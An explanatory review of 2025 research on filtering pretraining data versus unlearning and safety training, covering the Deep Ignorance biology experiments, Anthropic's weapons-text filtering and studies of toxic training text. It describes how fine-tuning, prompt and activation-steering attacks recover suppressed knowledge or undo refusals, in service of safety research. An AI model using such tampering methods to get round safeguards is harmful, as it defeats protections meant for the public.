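# Removing scientific knowledge and suppressing toxic behaviour in language models: why the two may behave differently

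## Knowledge, propensities and the ways of removing them

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large collection of text, to continue whatever text a user gives it. Developers would rather the program did not reproduce some of that text, such as abusive posts from internet forums, or technical papers that could help someone cause harm. They can remove it before the program learns from it, or they can let the program learn from everything and correct its behaviour afterwards. Most widely known safeguards rely on later correction. In 2025 three research groups published experiments on removing text beforehand, and their results seem to conflict.

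In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on certain biological subjects from the training data, and the resulting models still scored below an unfiltered model after long retraining on the missing subject. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that training on a measured amount of toxic text made a model's toxicity easier to reduce later. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that a model trained only on the safest text was easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues compared these findings and asked why filtering seems to durably prevent unwanted scientific knowledge but not toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests.

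### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. O'Brien and colleagues used a main corpus of about 500 billion tokens in some 410 million web documents, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document.

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69, and one to which it gave one in a hundred costs 4.6. The average over a text of T tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

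loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Li and colleagues used this quantity to check whether making a model less toxic had damaged its general language ability. Their small model trained on clean text scored 2.60 on ordinary web pages. Since e^2.60 is about 13.5, the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens.

After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Each adjustment is called a step. The loss is calculated the same way for facts and behaviour, so training on an abusive forum thread makes the model more likely to produce the next insult, just as training on a chemistry textbook makes it more likely to produce the right boiling point.

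Pretraining is the first and longest run of this procedure. For O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-weight models, it took 119,209 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each. The amount of text in a step matters when authors report how many steps of retraining a safeguard survived. In the later attacks on these models, a step covered at most 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 1/128 of the text in a pretraining step.

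Many developers finish pretraining with a shorter phase called annealing, or midtraining, in which they reset the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and raise the share of high-quality and specialised text. O'Brien and colleagues annealed on 50 billion tokens. Half came from web pages new to the model, about 30% from academic papers and reference works, and about 20% from instructions and worked questions. A filter therefore has to cover annealing as well as the earlier phase, because the annealing data is richer in science.

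Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training adjusts the weights again, with far less text. It may use next-token training on example conversations, or training on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one. Maini and colleagues trained their models on general conversations and examples of how to handle harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues omitted formal instruction training because they wanted to measure what their models could answer and did not need fluent chatbots.

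Who can train a model further depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them on its own servers, where it can screen what users type and what the model returns, and customers can retrain the model only through the developer's own service, if at all. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can change its weights and internal activity without restriction, and no developer can recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the biology study, argues that suppressing knowledge after a model has learned it is plausible only where users reach the model through monitored interfaces. Durability therefore matters mainly for open-weight models, although it also matters for closed models whose weights might leak or whose developers sell retraining.

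### Two kinds of target

O'Brien and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean precise content, such as a scientific or engineering fact. A model that gives the boiling point of ethanol as 78 °C without a reference text must hold that figure somewhere in its weights, because no general style of answering would supply it. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, and it doesn't require precise content. For example, a model that answers a request for a soup recipe with an insult shows a propensity, and almost any insult would show the same one. O'Brien and colleagues class toxicity, attempted compliance with harmful requests and adherence to a set of principles as propensities.

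A model can attempt a harmful task without knowing how to do it. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help anyone make one even if it never refuses. An ordinary commercial assistant may have the knowledge but decline to give it. A harmful answer that works usually requires both the knowledge and the propensity to comply, so a score that measures only propensity can mislead. When Hossain and colleagues set no limit on how much attacks could damage a model, some of the resulting models scored as dangerous on a measure of compliance but had lost much of the competence that would make their compliance useful.

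*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly distinguishes filtering data to limit dangerous capabilities from filtering it to limit misalignment risk. The second includes shifting a model's character, or reducing the number of stories about misbehaving AI that a model might imitate.

### Three ways to intervene

Data filtering acts before learning. It changes the corpus, by whole document or by single token, so that the unwanted text never moves the weights. Two figures describe how well a filter does this:

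precision = unwanted documents removed ÷ all documents removed

recall = unwanted documents removed ÷ all unwanted documents

O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and discarded any document that contained at least two of them. On a labelled test set, this filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to remove (its recall), but 42% of the documents it discarded were good text (a precision of 58%). When they added general web text to the test set, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%. Precision on the real corpus was probably lower still, because unwanted documents are much rarer on the web than in the test set. Recall may also have been lower, because the expert labels came almost entirely from scientific papers, and the same fact may turn up in a lecture transcript or a news story that looks quite different. Even with a true recall of 98%, if one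 in a hundred of those 410 million web documents were on the target subject, the filter would miss about 82,000.

Whether text is toxic or harmful is a matter of degree. Maini and colleagues used two classifiers to score documents for risk from 0 to 5, and kept the higher score to raise recall. The precision and recall of such a filter depend on the threshold its users choose, which is less true of a filter based on a list of virus names.

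Unlearning acts on a model that has already learned. Its user supplies examples from the subject to be removed, the forget domain, and from subjects to be left alone, the retain domain, and then adjusts the weights so that ability falls in the one and holds in the other. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, put this double aim into a single score:

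S = [(W − W′) − (U − U′)] ÷ (W − W_chance)

W is the model's accuracy on questions from the forget domain, and U is an average measure of its general ability. A prime marks values after unlearning. A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on the forget domain and has lost no general ability. The best method tested, representation rerouting, reduced accuracy on a biology test from 0.70 to 0.26, where guessing gives 0.25, and general ability from about 0.65 to about 0.64. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96. The score measures only the model's answers, so a model that still stored every fact in a form it no longer used could also reach 0.96.

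Behavioural safety training, the usual form of correction in post-training, teaches the model to decline or avoid certain outputs. It does not aim to remove anything, and it leaves the model's knowledge roughly unchanged. Hossain and colleagues draw the same contrast between refusal-based and ignorance-based safeguards. The line between safety training and unlearning is not sharp, though. Representation rerouting, better known as circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of selected text, and Che and colleagues tested it both for unlearning biology and for making refusals more robust.

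### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is to put plain questions to the model. For the biology work, these come from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of about 1,270 four-option questions on knowledge that stands in for more dangerous material. Passing means scoring near 25%, the rate of guessing, but a model can beat that rate without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and that three other models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. They therefore used a reduced set without those questions, and also a version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. A pass shows only that the model does not produce the content when asked in the ordinary way, since a model that retains the knowledge but does not reveal it would also pass. The equivalent test for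 a propensity scores the toxicity of the model's ordinary output or counts the harmful requests it complies with.

Testers then turn to prompts designed to draw the behaviour out. Few-shot prompting places worked examples ahead of the question, and other methods search automatically for wording that overcomes a refusal. As early as 2020, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues found in *RealToxicityPrompts* that further training made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that their continuations of a given prompt could still be toxic. A pass shows only that none of the prompts tried worked. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Prompts that contain the missing information test whether a model can use a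 text it has been given, not whether it holds the content.

A more intrusive test alters activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the model computes. In the simplest case, the tester picks a direction v and replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Defenders use this method, called steering, to change a model's behaviour, and Li and colleagues used it to steer their models away from toxicity. Attackers look for a shift that brings suppressed content back. Che and colleagues required one shift to work across all questions, so that a success would reflect something the model already held and not an answer forced on it. A pass is evidence that the model does not still hold the content intact behind a refusal that a small shift would bypass. As with prompts, a pass covers only the shifts that testers tried.

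The most demanding test of removal is further training, and what the result shows depends on the training text. Benign fine-tuning uses text unrelated to the target, such as encyclopedia articles or school mathematics. If a forbidden ability returns, the model must have kept it, because that text could not have taught it. Adversarial fine-tuning uses text on the target itself and may teach the subject afresh. The ability's return then proves little by itself, and the amount of training it took is more informative. Che and colleagues could undo the unlearning methods they tested within 16 training steps, which looks far more like recovering existing knowledge than learning it again.

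Research groups judge attacks and defences by different criteria. EleutherAI calls a filtered model tamper-resistant if its benchmark score after the attack stays below that of the unfiltered model, and does not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data. Hossain and colleagues, who study refusal, count an attack as successful when compliance with harmful requests rises while general ability falls by no more than a tenth. They also report a review that found developers often claimed their defences could resist thousands of steps or more, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

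These differences in measurement could explain part of the puzzle. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers from base models after attacks on the target subject. Maini and colleagues counted harmful answers from much smaller assistants after benign fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues rated the toxicity of small models under steering. O'Brien and colleagues reduced these differences by running prompt, activation and fine-tuning attacks on the models of Maini and colleagues. But no group in this exchange removed both a fact and a manner of responding from the same corpus and ran the same tests on the resulting models.

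### The explanations on offer

Li and colleagues hold that training a model on enough toxic text makes its toxicity easier to control, because the model forms a distinct internal representation of toxicity that later methods can find and suppress. O'Brien and colleagues answer that the two targets differ in kind, since exposure may help with a propensity, but an attacker cannot extract a precise fact that the model never learned. A central claim of Maini and colleagues, that "alignment is not unlearning", suggests that the stage of intervention matters more than the target, because post-training only hides what the model learned in pretraining. The remaining explanation is that a specialised fact may come from a few recognisable texts, nearly all of which a filter can catch, whereas examples of a propensity may be spread across the whole web in forms no filter recognises.

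These accounts overlap. O'Brien and colleagues describe knowledge both as precise and as arising from a small subset of training documents, so their hypothesis combines a claim about the kind of thing being removed with a claim about how many documents it comes from. The two claims would lead to different predictions for a fact that appears throughout the training data, or for a manner confined to a small part of the web. The paper by Maini and colleagues supports the explanation by stage but also poses a difficulty for it. Filtering is the earliest intervention, yet successful attacks rose from 38.8% to 43.8% when they relied on filtering alone.

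## Filtering biology text out of pretraining

The evidence that developers can keep precise knowledge out of a model comes mainly from one experiment, which O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained several models from scratch with the same design, settings and number of tokens, and varied only the documents. This isolates the effect of the documents better than most comparisons in the field, where the safeguarded model and the one it is compared with often differ in several ways at once.

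### Building the filter

The filter targeted the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a benchmark that comes with 24,453 scientific papers on that subject (the forget set) and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers in the forget set, then ran the model over the list again to confirm that each term was relevant. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on the target subject, which left 6,178 terms in the final blocklist.

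A document with fewer than two of these terms passes without further inspection. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way, after only a simple text search. The pipeline can send the rest to a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which estimates the probability that a text is on the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Because almost all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, they added web pages labelled by Llama and copies of the papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. They also set a very low threshold for removal, so that the pipeline removed a whole document if any passage scored above 0.0105, or roughly a 1% chance of being on the target subject. With a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

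Running both stages over all the data, including preparing the classifier, took 0.83% as much computation as training a model. About half of that went on generating synthetic examples, so a developer training a larger model might use a smaller share of its computation on filtering.

The two main filtered models differ only in how their annealing data was filtered. For the "strong filter", O'Brien and colleagues used only the keyword list in both stages and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of annealing documents (about 8.3 million). The "weak filter" was the same during pretraining, but for annealing they passed the flagged documents to the classifier and removed 4.96% of all annealing documents. They replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw a similar share of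 science. Both filtered models repeated a little of their remaining text to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model.

Much of the discarded text was harmless. The documents that the weak filter removed from the annealing data included a news story on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have taken too much work, but they acknowledge that false positives were probably common. Filtering this crudely makes it easier to keep the target knowledge out but harder to leave everything else intact, so the scores on unrelated subjects matter as much as the biology scores.

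### What the models scored

A raw WMDP-Bio score overstates knowledge because a model can guess some answers from the options alone. To find such questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models only the answer options, and the models scored between 50% and 55% overall. The 405 questions that all three got right form the "shortcut" set, and the other 868 form the "robust" set.

The version that hides the options, here called the fill-in test, uses 1,076 of the questions. It leaves out questions that make sense only when the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and it adjusts each answer's probability for length so that short answers have no advantage.

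| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Fill-in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the robust questions, the unfiltered model scored 18.2 points above guessing. Filtering cut that lead by about half, to 9.7 points with the strong filter and 8.9 with the weak one. The 0.8-point difference between the filters means little, because with 868 questions the standard error of a score is about 1.6 points. But both filtered models still beat guessing by about nine points, which is far too much to be luck.

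Some of that lead may be real knowledge, since the filter will have missed some documents and a model with ordinary school biology can sometimes rule out a wrong option. But the robust set still contains questions with shortcuts, because a question was removed only if all three models guessed it correctly. Their overall scores imply that the three models answered between 27% and 34% of the robust questions correctly from the options alone. The filtered models, which did see the questions, scored 34% to 35%. The comparison is imperfect because the three guessing models were much larger and may have used their knowledge of biology to recognise a true statement among the options. Even so, the filtered models' remaining lead need not reflect much of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

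The fill-in test supports this reading. Neither filtered model did measurably better than guessing, given the test's standard error of about 1.3 points. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to raise the scores by shifting the models' internal activations. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in test, and they suspect it taught the model general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

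A model can score at chance on the fill-in test and still know something about the subject, though, because the test is hard even for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 72.43% on all the questions but only 46.28% on the fill-in test. The unfiltered model in this experiment scored just 11 points above chance, so filtering had little room to lower the score. The fill-in score may therefore understate what the filtered models know, although the multiple-choice score probably overstates it.

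The filter might instead have lowered the scores by removing so many exam-like documents that the model could not handle multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, with any that the keyword list flagged removed. The unfiltered model's score on the robust questions rose by 2.07 points and the weakly filtered model's by 1.96. The gap stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format cannot explain it.

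Filtering barely changed general ability. O'Brien and colleagues used four common tests: MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects; PIQA and HellaSwag, which test everyday common sense; and LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model averaged 56.05%, the strongly filtered model 55.53% and the weakly filtered one 57.88%. On MMLU alone, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. Nearly all of the weakly filtered model's gain in average score came from LAMBADA, on which the extra multiple-choice training also moved scores by eight to ten points, so the gain is not evidence that filtering improves a model. Two further combinations of the filters gave similar results, with robust scores of 35% to 37% and fill-in scores of 25% to 26%, so the effect does not depend on one particular setting.

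A more serious reservation is that the filter had less knowledge to keep out than a filter for a competitive model would. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. The other open models they tested, with between 4 and 8 billion weights, scored from 61% to 72%. A filter with the same recall would also miss more documents in a training set many times larger, and we cannot tell from the experiment how many such documents a model needs to learn the subject.

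### Training the subject back in

A low score would be of little use for an open-weight model if a few minutes of further training raised it again. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their models on the forget set itself, which includes the papers behind the benchmark's questions. They attacked each model four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added weights. Each attack went through the papers twice, covering about 160,000 passages, or 305 million tokens, in 10,000 steps. They list ten earlier studies for comparison, whose reported maximum step counts and batch sizes imply at most 64,000 passages.

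Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still finished noticeably below the unfiltered one. A model that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after only a little training. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best post-training methods they tried.

Because the attack text teaches the subject, how quickly a model improves matters more than whether it improves. The circuit-broken model recovered quickly, as expected if it still held the knowledge. The filtered models improved slowly and incompletely, as expected if they were learning the material for the first time. They also had little text to learn from, since 305 million tokens is equal to less than 0.06% of their original training data.

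O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that the protection is permanent. They write that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps almost certainly has the computing power and skill to run thousands more. One of their own attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training text. The makers of the WMDP datasets and tests reported spending over $200,000 on them, and that material is only a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous text. Dangerous text might be much harder to assemble, but O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting it relates to the success of an attack that uses it. In their blog post, they therefore hope only that filtering will be enough against people who are short of data.

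### Adding false biology

If leaving out true statements makes a model resistant, adding false ones might make it more so. O'Brien and colleagues had some reason to expect this, because Anthropic had already reported some success at changing a model's beliefs with synthetic documents. O'Brien's team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the forget set in two ways. One version altered names, numbers and technical terms but was meant to still seem plausible to a non-expert. The other kept the topic of each paragraph but filled it with school-level vocabulary about the parts of a cell, which made it nearly nonsensical. The team then mixed these documents into the annealing data of strongly filtered models.

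Training on the false documents seemed to slow the models' relearning slightly on the multiple-choice questions, but it gave no improvement on the other tests and often raised the scores it was meant to lower. This surprised the researchers, since false biology cannot teach correct answers if the rewriting went as planned. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology vocabulary to exploit shortcuts in the questions. They also rewrote each document separately, so the falsehoods were not consistent with one another, and a model may need a consistent false account to learn it in place of the truth.

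If nonsense about biology can raise a WMDP-Bio score, some of the filtered models' improvement during the retraining attacks may also have come from familiarity with the vocabulary, and the models would have relearned less than their scores suggest. O'Brien and colleagues did not separate this familiarity from relearned knowledge.

### Anthropic's experiment with weapons-related text

In the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic with a broader target, covering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless examples, and answers to WMDP questions from a version trained only to be helpful as harmful ones.

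They tried six ways of detecting harmful text, ranging from a simple list of names to a large language model that classified each document using a written definition. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked best on the synthetic examples, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). A much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task reached 0.94. They used the small model because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus.

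Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second filtering step made the results worse, even though it had done best on the synthetic examples. The model trained with that filter scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the one trained with no filtering. Chen and colleagues think real web documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier's score on a tidy labelled set is probably a poor guide to what it will catch in a real corpus. The two-stage design is less likely to be the cause, since a two-stage filter worked for O'Brien and colleagues.

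To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

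Two thirds of the model's lead over guessing remained. By the same calculation, the strong filter in the biology experiment removed 46% of the lead on all WMDP-Bio questions, and the weak filter 42%. These percentages are only loosely comparable because the two experiments used different models, data and subjects. But both teams found a clear drop on the target subject and little damage elsewhere. Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Their mathematics results were noisier and moved in both directions as they varied the threshold.

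Their result shows that removing text reduces what a model knows, which is only half of the case for filtering. They left to future work how much of that knowledge an attacker could recover by fine-tuning or prompting. They also suggested filtering out papers on how an AI system might deceive or sabotage, hoping to make models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. Their experiment tested whether filtering reduces knowledge, which is relevant to the first aim, but not whether it changes a model's propensities, as the second would require.

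Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later project that offers some evidence on durability outside biology. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, tested a method that confines a subject to a removable part of the model, using filtered models as the standard to match. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. When the researchers retrained the models on a small amount of the missing material, the new method resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, whereas a little fine-tuning restored what an unlearning method had suppressed. The new method also matched filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the effect of removing a subject grew with size. This suggests that filtering's effect does not fade as models grow, at least within that range. However,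 the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or complete tasks.

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants a second version of a model for vetted biologists has to train it separately. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that filtering could not remove them without removing much useful science, however good the classifier. WMDP-Bio is not a strong test of this, because many of its questions test specific facts, which are the easiest kind of knowledge to keep out.

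### Limits of the evidence

Public experiments of this kind are rare. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the biology study, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that few academic or non-profit groups can afford them, and that companies avoid revealing how they train their models. The same article quotes OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, which mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had published precise details of what it removed or how it judged the result. In January 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* still described such filtering as mostly neglected in the literature.

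O'Brien and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is its narrow scope. They studied text-only models of a single size, without instruction training, and measured knowledge of one subject with multiple-choice questions. They call for tests on larger and more capable models, partly to learn how the effect changes with scale. In the longer version of the paper, they add that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist. They took the benchmark's definition of the target as given, so they did not have to decide which biology a model ought to know. Removing close to a tenth of the documents may also have had effects that standard tests do not detect.

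They also describe two limits that filtering has in principle. It does not stop a model from using information that someone places in the prompt, and it appears not to suppress propensities such as toxicity. They base the second point on the results of Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues, and on their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight models.

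## Training on toxic text can make toxicity easier to control

Doubts about filtering out toxic text predate the 2025 experiments. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it. The loss of recognition might matter more than the drop in toxic output to a developer who plans to correct a model's behaviour after pretraining.

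Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, to compare ways of choosing pretraining text. In the toxicity experiments, they scored texts with the Perspective API, an automated rater whose scores run from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They removed every text that scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.3, removed 39% of C4, a large public collection of web pages. They measured how often each model produced toxic text in response to prompts. To measure how well the models recognised toxicity, they fine-tuned each one on labelled examples of hateful and harmless statements and tested it on new ones.

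Compared with training on all of C4, the strictest filter cut toxic output by 52% and recognition scores by 5%. Removing the least toxic 8% of the text raised toxic output by 16% and recognition scores by 1.4%. Most of the strictest filter's loss in recognition came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on the later of its two rounds fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell from 91.1 to 90.2.

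Although filtering halved the unwanted output with only a small loss of recognition, Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers give priority to recognition during pretraining, because other methods can curb toxic output later. Part of the loss may reflect the smaller amount of training text, since the strictest filter also lowered scores on unrelated questions by an average of 2.7%. That cannot explain why recognition improved when they removed the least toxic documents, which also left the model with less text. But a model that classifies toxic statements well after fine-tuning will not necessarily avoid making them, and the experiment did not test whether better recognition makes later correction easier.

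### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

Li and colleagues tested that missing step. The strongest case for training on toxic text starts from the fact that a model trained on clean text can still produce toxic text. Their model trained only on C4 had an average toxicity of 41.40 out of 100 on ToxiGen prompts. Insults consist largely of ordinary words, and a model that has learned to continue text can continue a hostile prompt with more hostility. So even with a very good filter, a developer will need to correct the model after pretraining, and the correction has to act on whatever inside the model produces toxic text.

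If a model has learned about toxicity from only a few scattered examples, it may have no distinct representation of it. Suppressing toxicity will then either miss some of it or damage something else. The developer also loses little by letting the model learn the concept properly, since earlier work found that preference training bypasses the mechanisms behind toxic output without removing them.

The explanation that Li and colleagues offer is geometric. We can picture the activations at one point in a network as a position in a space with one dimension per activation. A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, called a feature. When a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so pushing the activations along one direction also moves them along others. The usual name for this crowding is superposition. To describe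 how badly it affects a single feature, they define the feature's entanglement:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, so v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the directions of features i and j. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to every other feature, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones. If toxicity had an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity would also shift them by 0.8 units along the line of some other feature.

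Li and colleagues measured entanglement in a toy network with only 4 dimensions. It learned to predict sequences from three artificial sources, each of which ran through the same four symbols by its own rule, and this gave it 12 features to represent. Some entanglement was unavoidable. For N directions in M dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, add up to at least N²/M, which here is 144/4 = 36. The 12 self-pairs account for 12 of this. At least 24 is left for the 132 pairs of different directions, an average of 24/132, or 8/44. The largest squared cosine cannot be below the average, so the largest entanglement is at least

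√[(N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M)] = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

In the trained networks, features from the well-represented sources had an entanglement of about 0.8, almost twice this minimum. Features from a source with little training data were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as the researchers raised that source's share. This supports the idea that networks represent rare concepts badly, but gives no reason to expect a concept to become clearer than other concepts once it is equally common.

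### Adding 4chan text to a small model

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained language models with about a billion weights. They used the same amount of C4 for every model and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussion, in proportions from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 points. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

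The amount of C4 stayed the same, so no model did worse because it had seen less clean text. But all the added text came from one forum, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of toxicity from that of informal conversation. The "clean" text was not perfectly clean either, so the experiment probably compares a little toxic text with a lot. The original C4 excludes pages that contain any word from a list of obscenities. When Longpre and colleagues applied such a list to their own copy, it removed 21% of the text, while the strictest Perspective threshold (0.3) removed 39%. At least 18% of their copy must therefore have scored above 0.3 without containing a listed word.

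Li and colleagues first checked whether the 4chan text had given the models a clearer representation of toxicity. They used probes, simple classifiers that try to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using only the activations of one attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none, and more heads reached the highest accuracies. The increase in highly accurate heads matters more than the average because their steering method adjusts only the best heads. However, probe accuracy measures how well toxic and harmless statements separate, not whether the direction that separates them overlaps with the directions for other concepts. They did not report entanglement for the language models, so the link to the toy experiment is indirect.

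They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. They prompted the models to give respectful output, and they steered 30 attention heads at a strength of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong). They also fine-tuned the models on example conversations and, separately, trained them on preferences between pairs of answers. They tested each version on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and used the Perspective API to rate the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. They used the loss on ordinary web text to measure how much general ability each version lost.

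| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
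| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.50 on ToxiGen against 41.40. With weak steering it was less toxic, scoring 16.25 against 36.30. This is the fairest comparison because weak steering raised the loss of both models by the same 0.03. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's score further, to 2.63, but raised its loss to 3.23, which is equivalent to uncertainty among 25 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 14. The clean model's loss rose only to 2.88, or about 18 tokens.

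This damage does not fit the geometric explanation well. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering at a given strength should do less damage to everything else. Weak steering did equal damage in both models, and medium and strong steering did about twice as much in the 4chan model. Training on 4chan text made steering remove more toxicity at each strength, but these figures give no sign that it made steering more precise.

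The size of the benefit also depends on the test. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave them about the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.28 against 13.33). The probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, and if the steering directions came from the same source, they would be expected to work best on ToxiGen prompts.

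Preference training gives better evidence that the benefit extends beyond steering. It lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score only from 41.40 to 38.86, but cut the 4chan model's from 49.50 to 27.45. The 4chan model's advantage was larger on *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the two models ended with nearly equal losses. Fine-tuning on example conversations left them less than three points apart on both tests, so exposure to toxic text does not help every kind of post-training equally.

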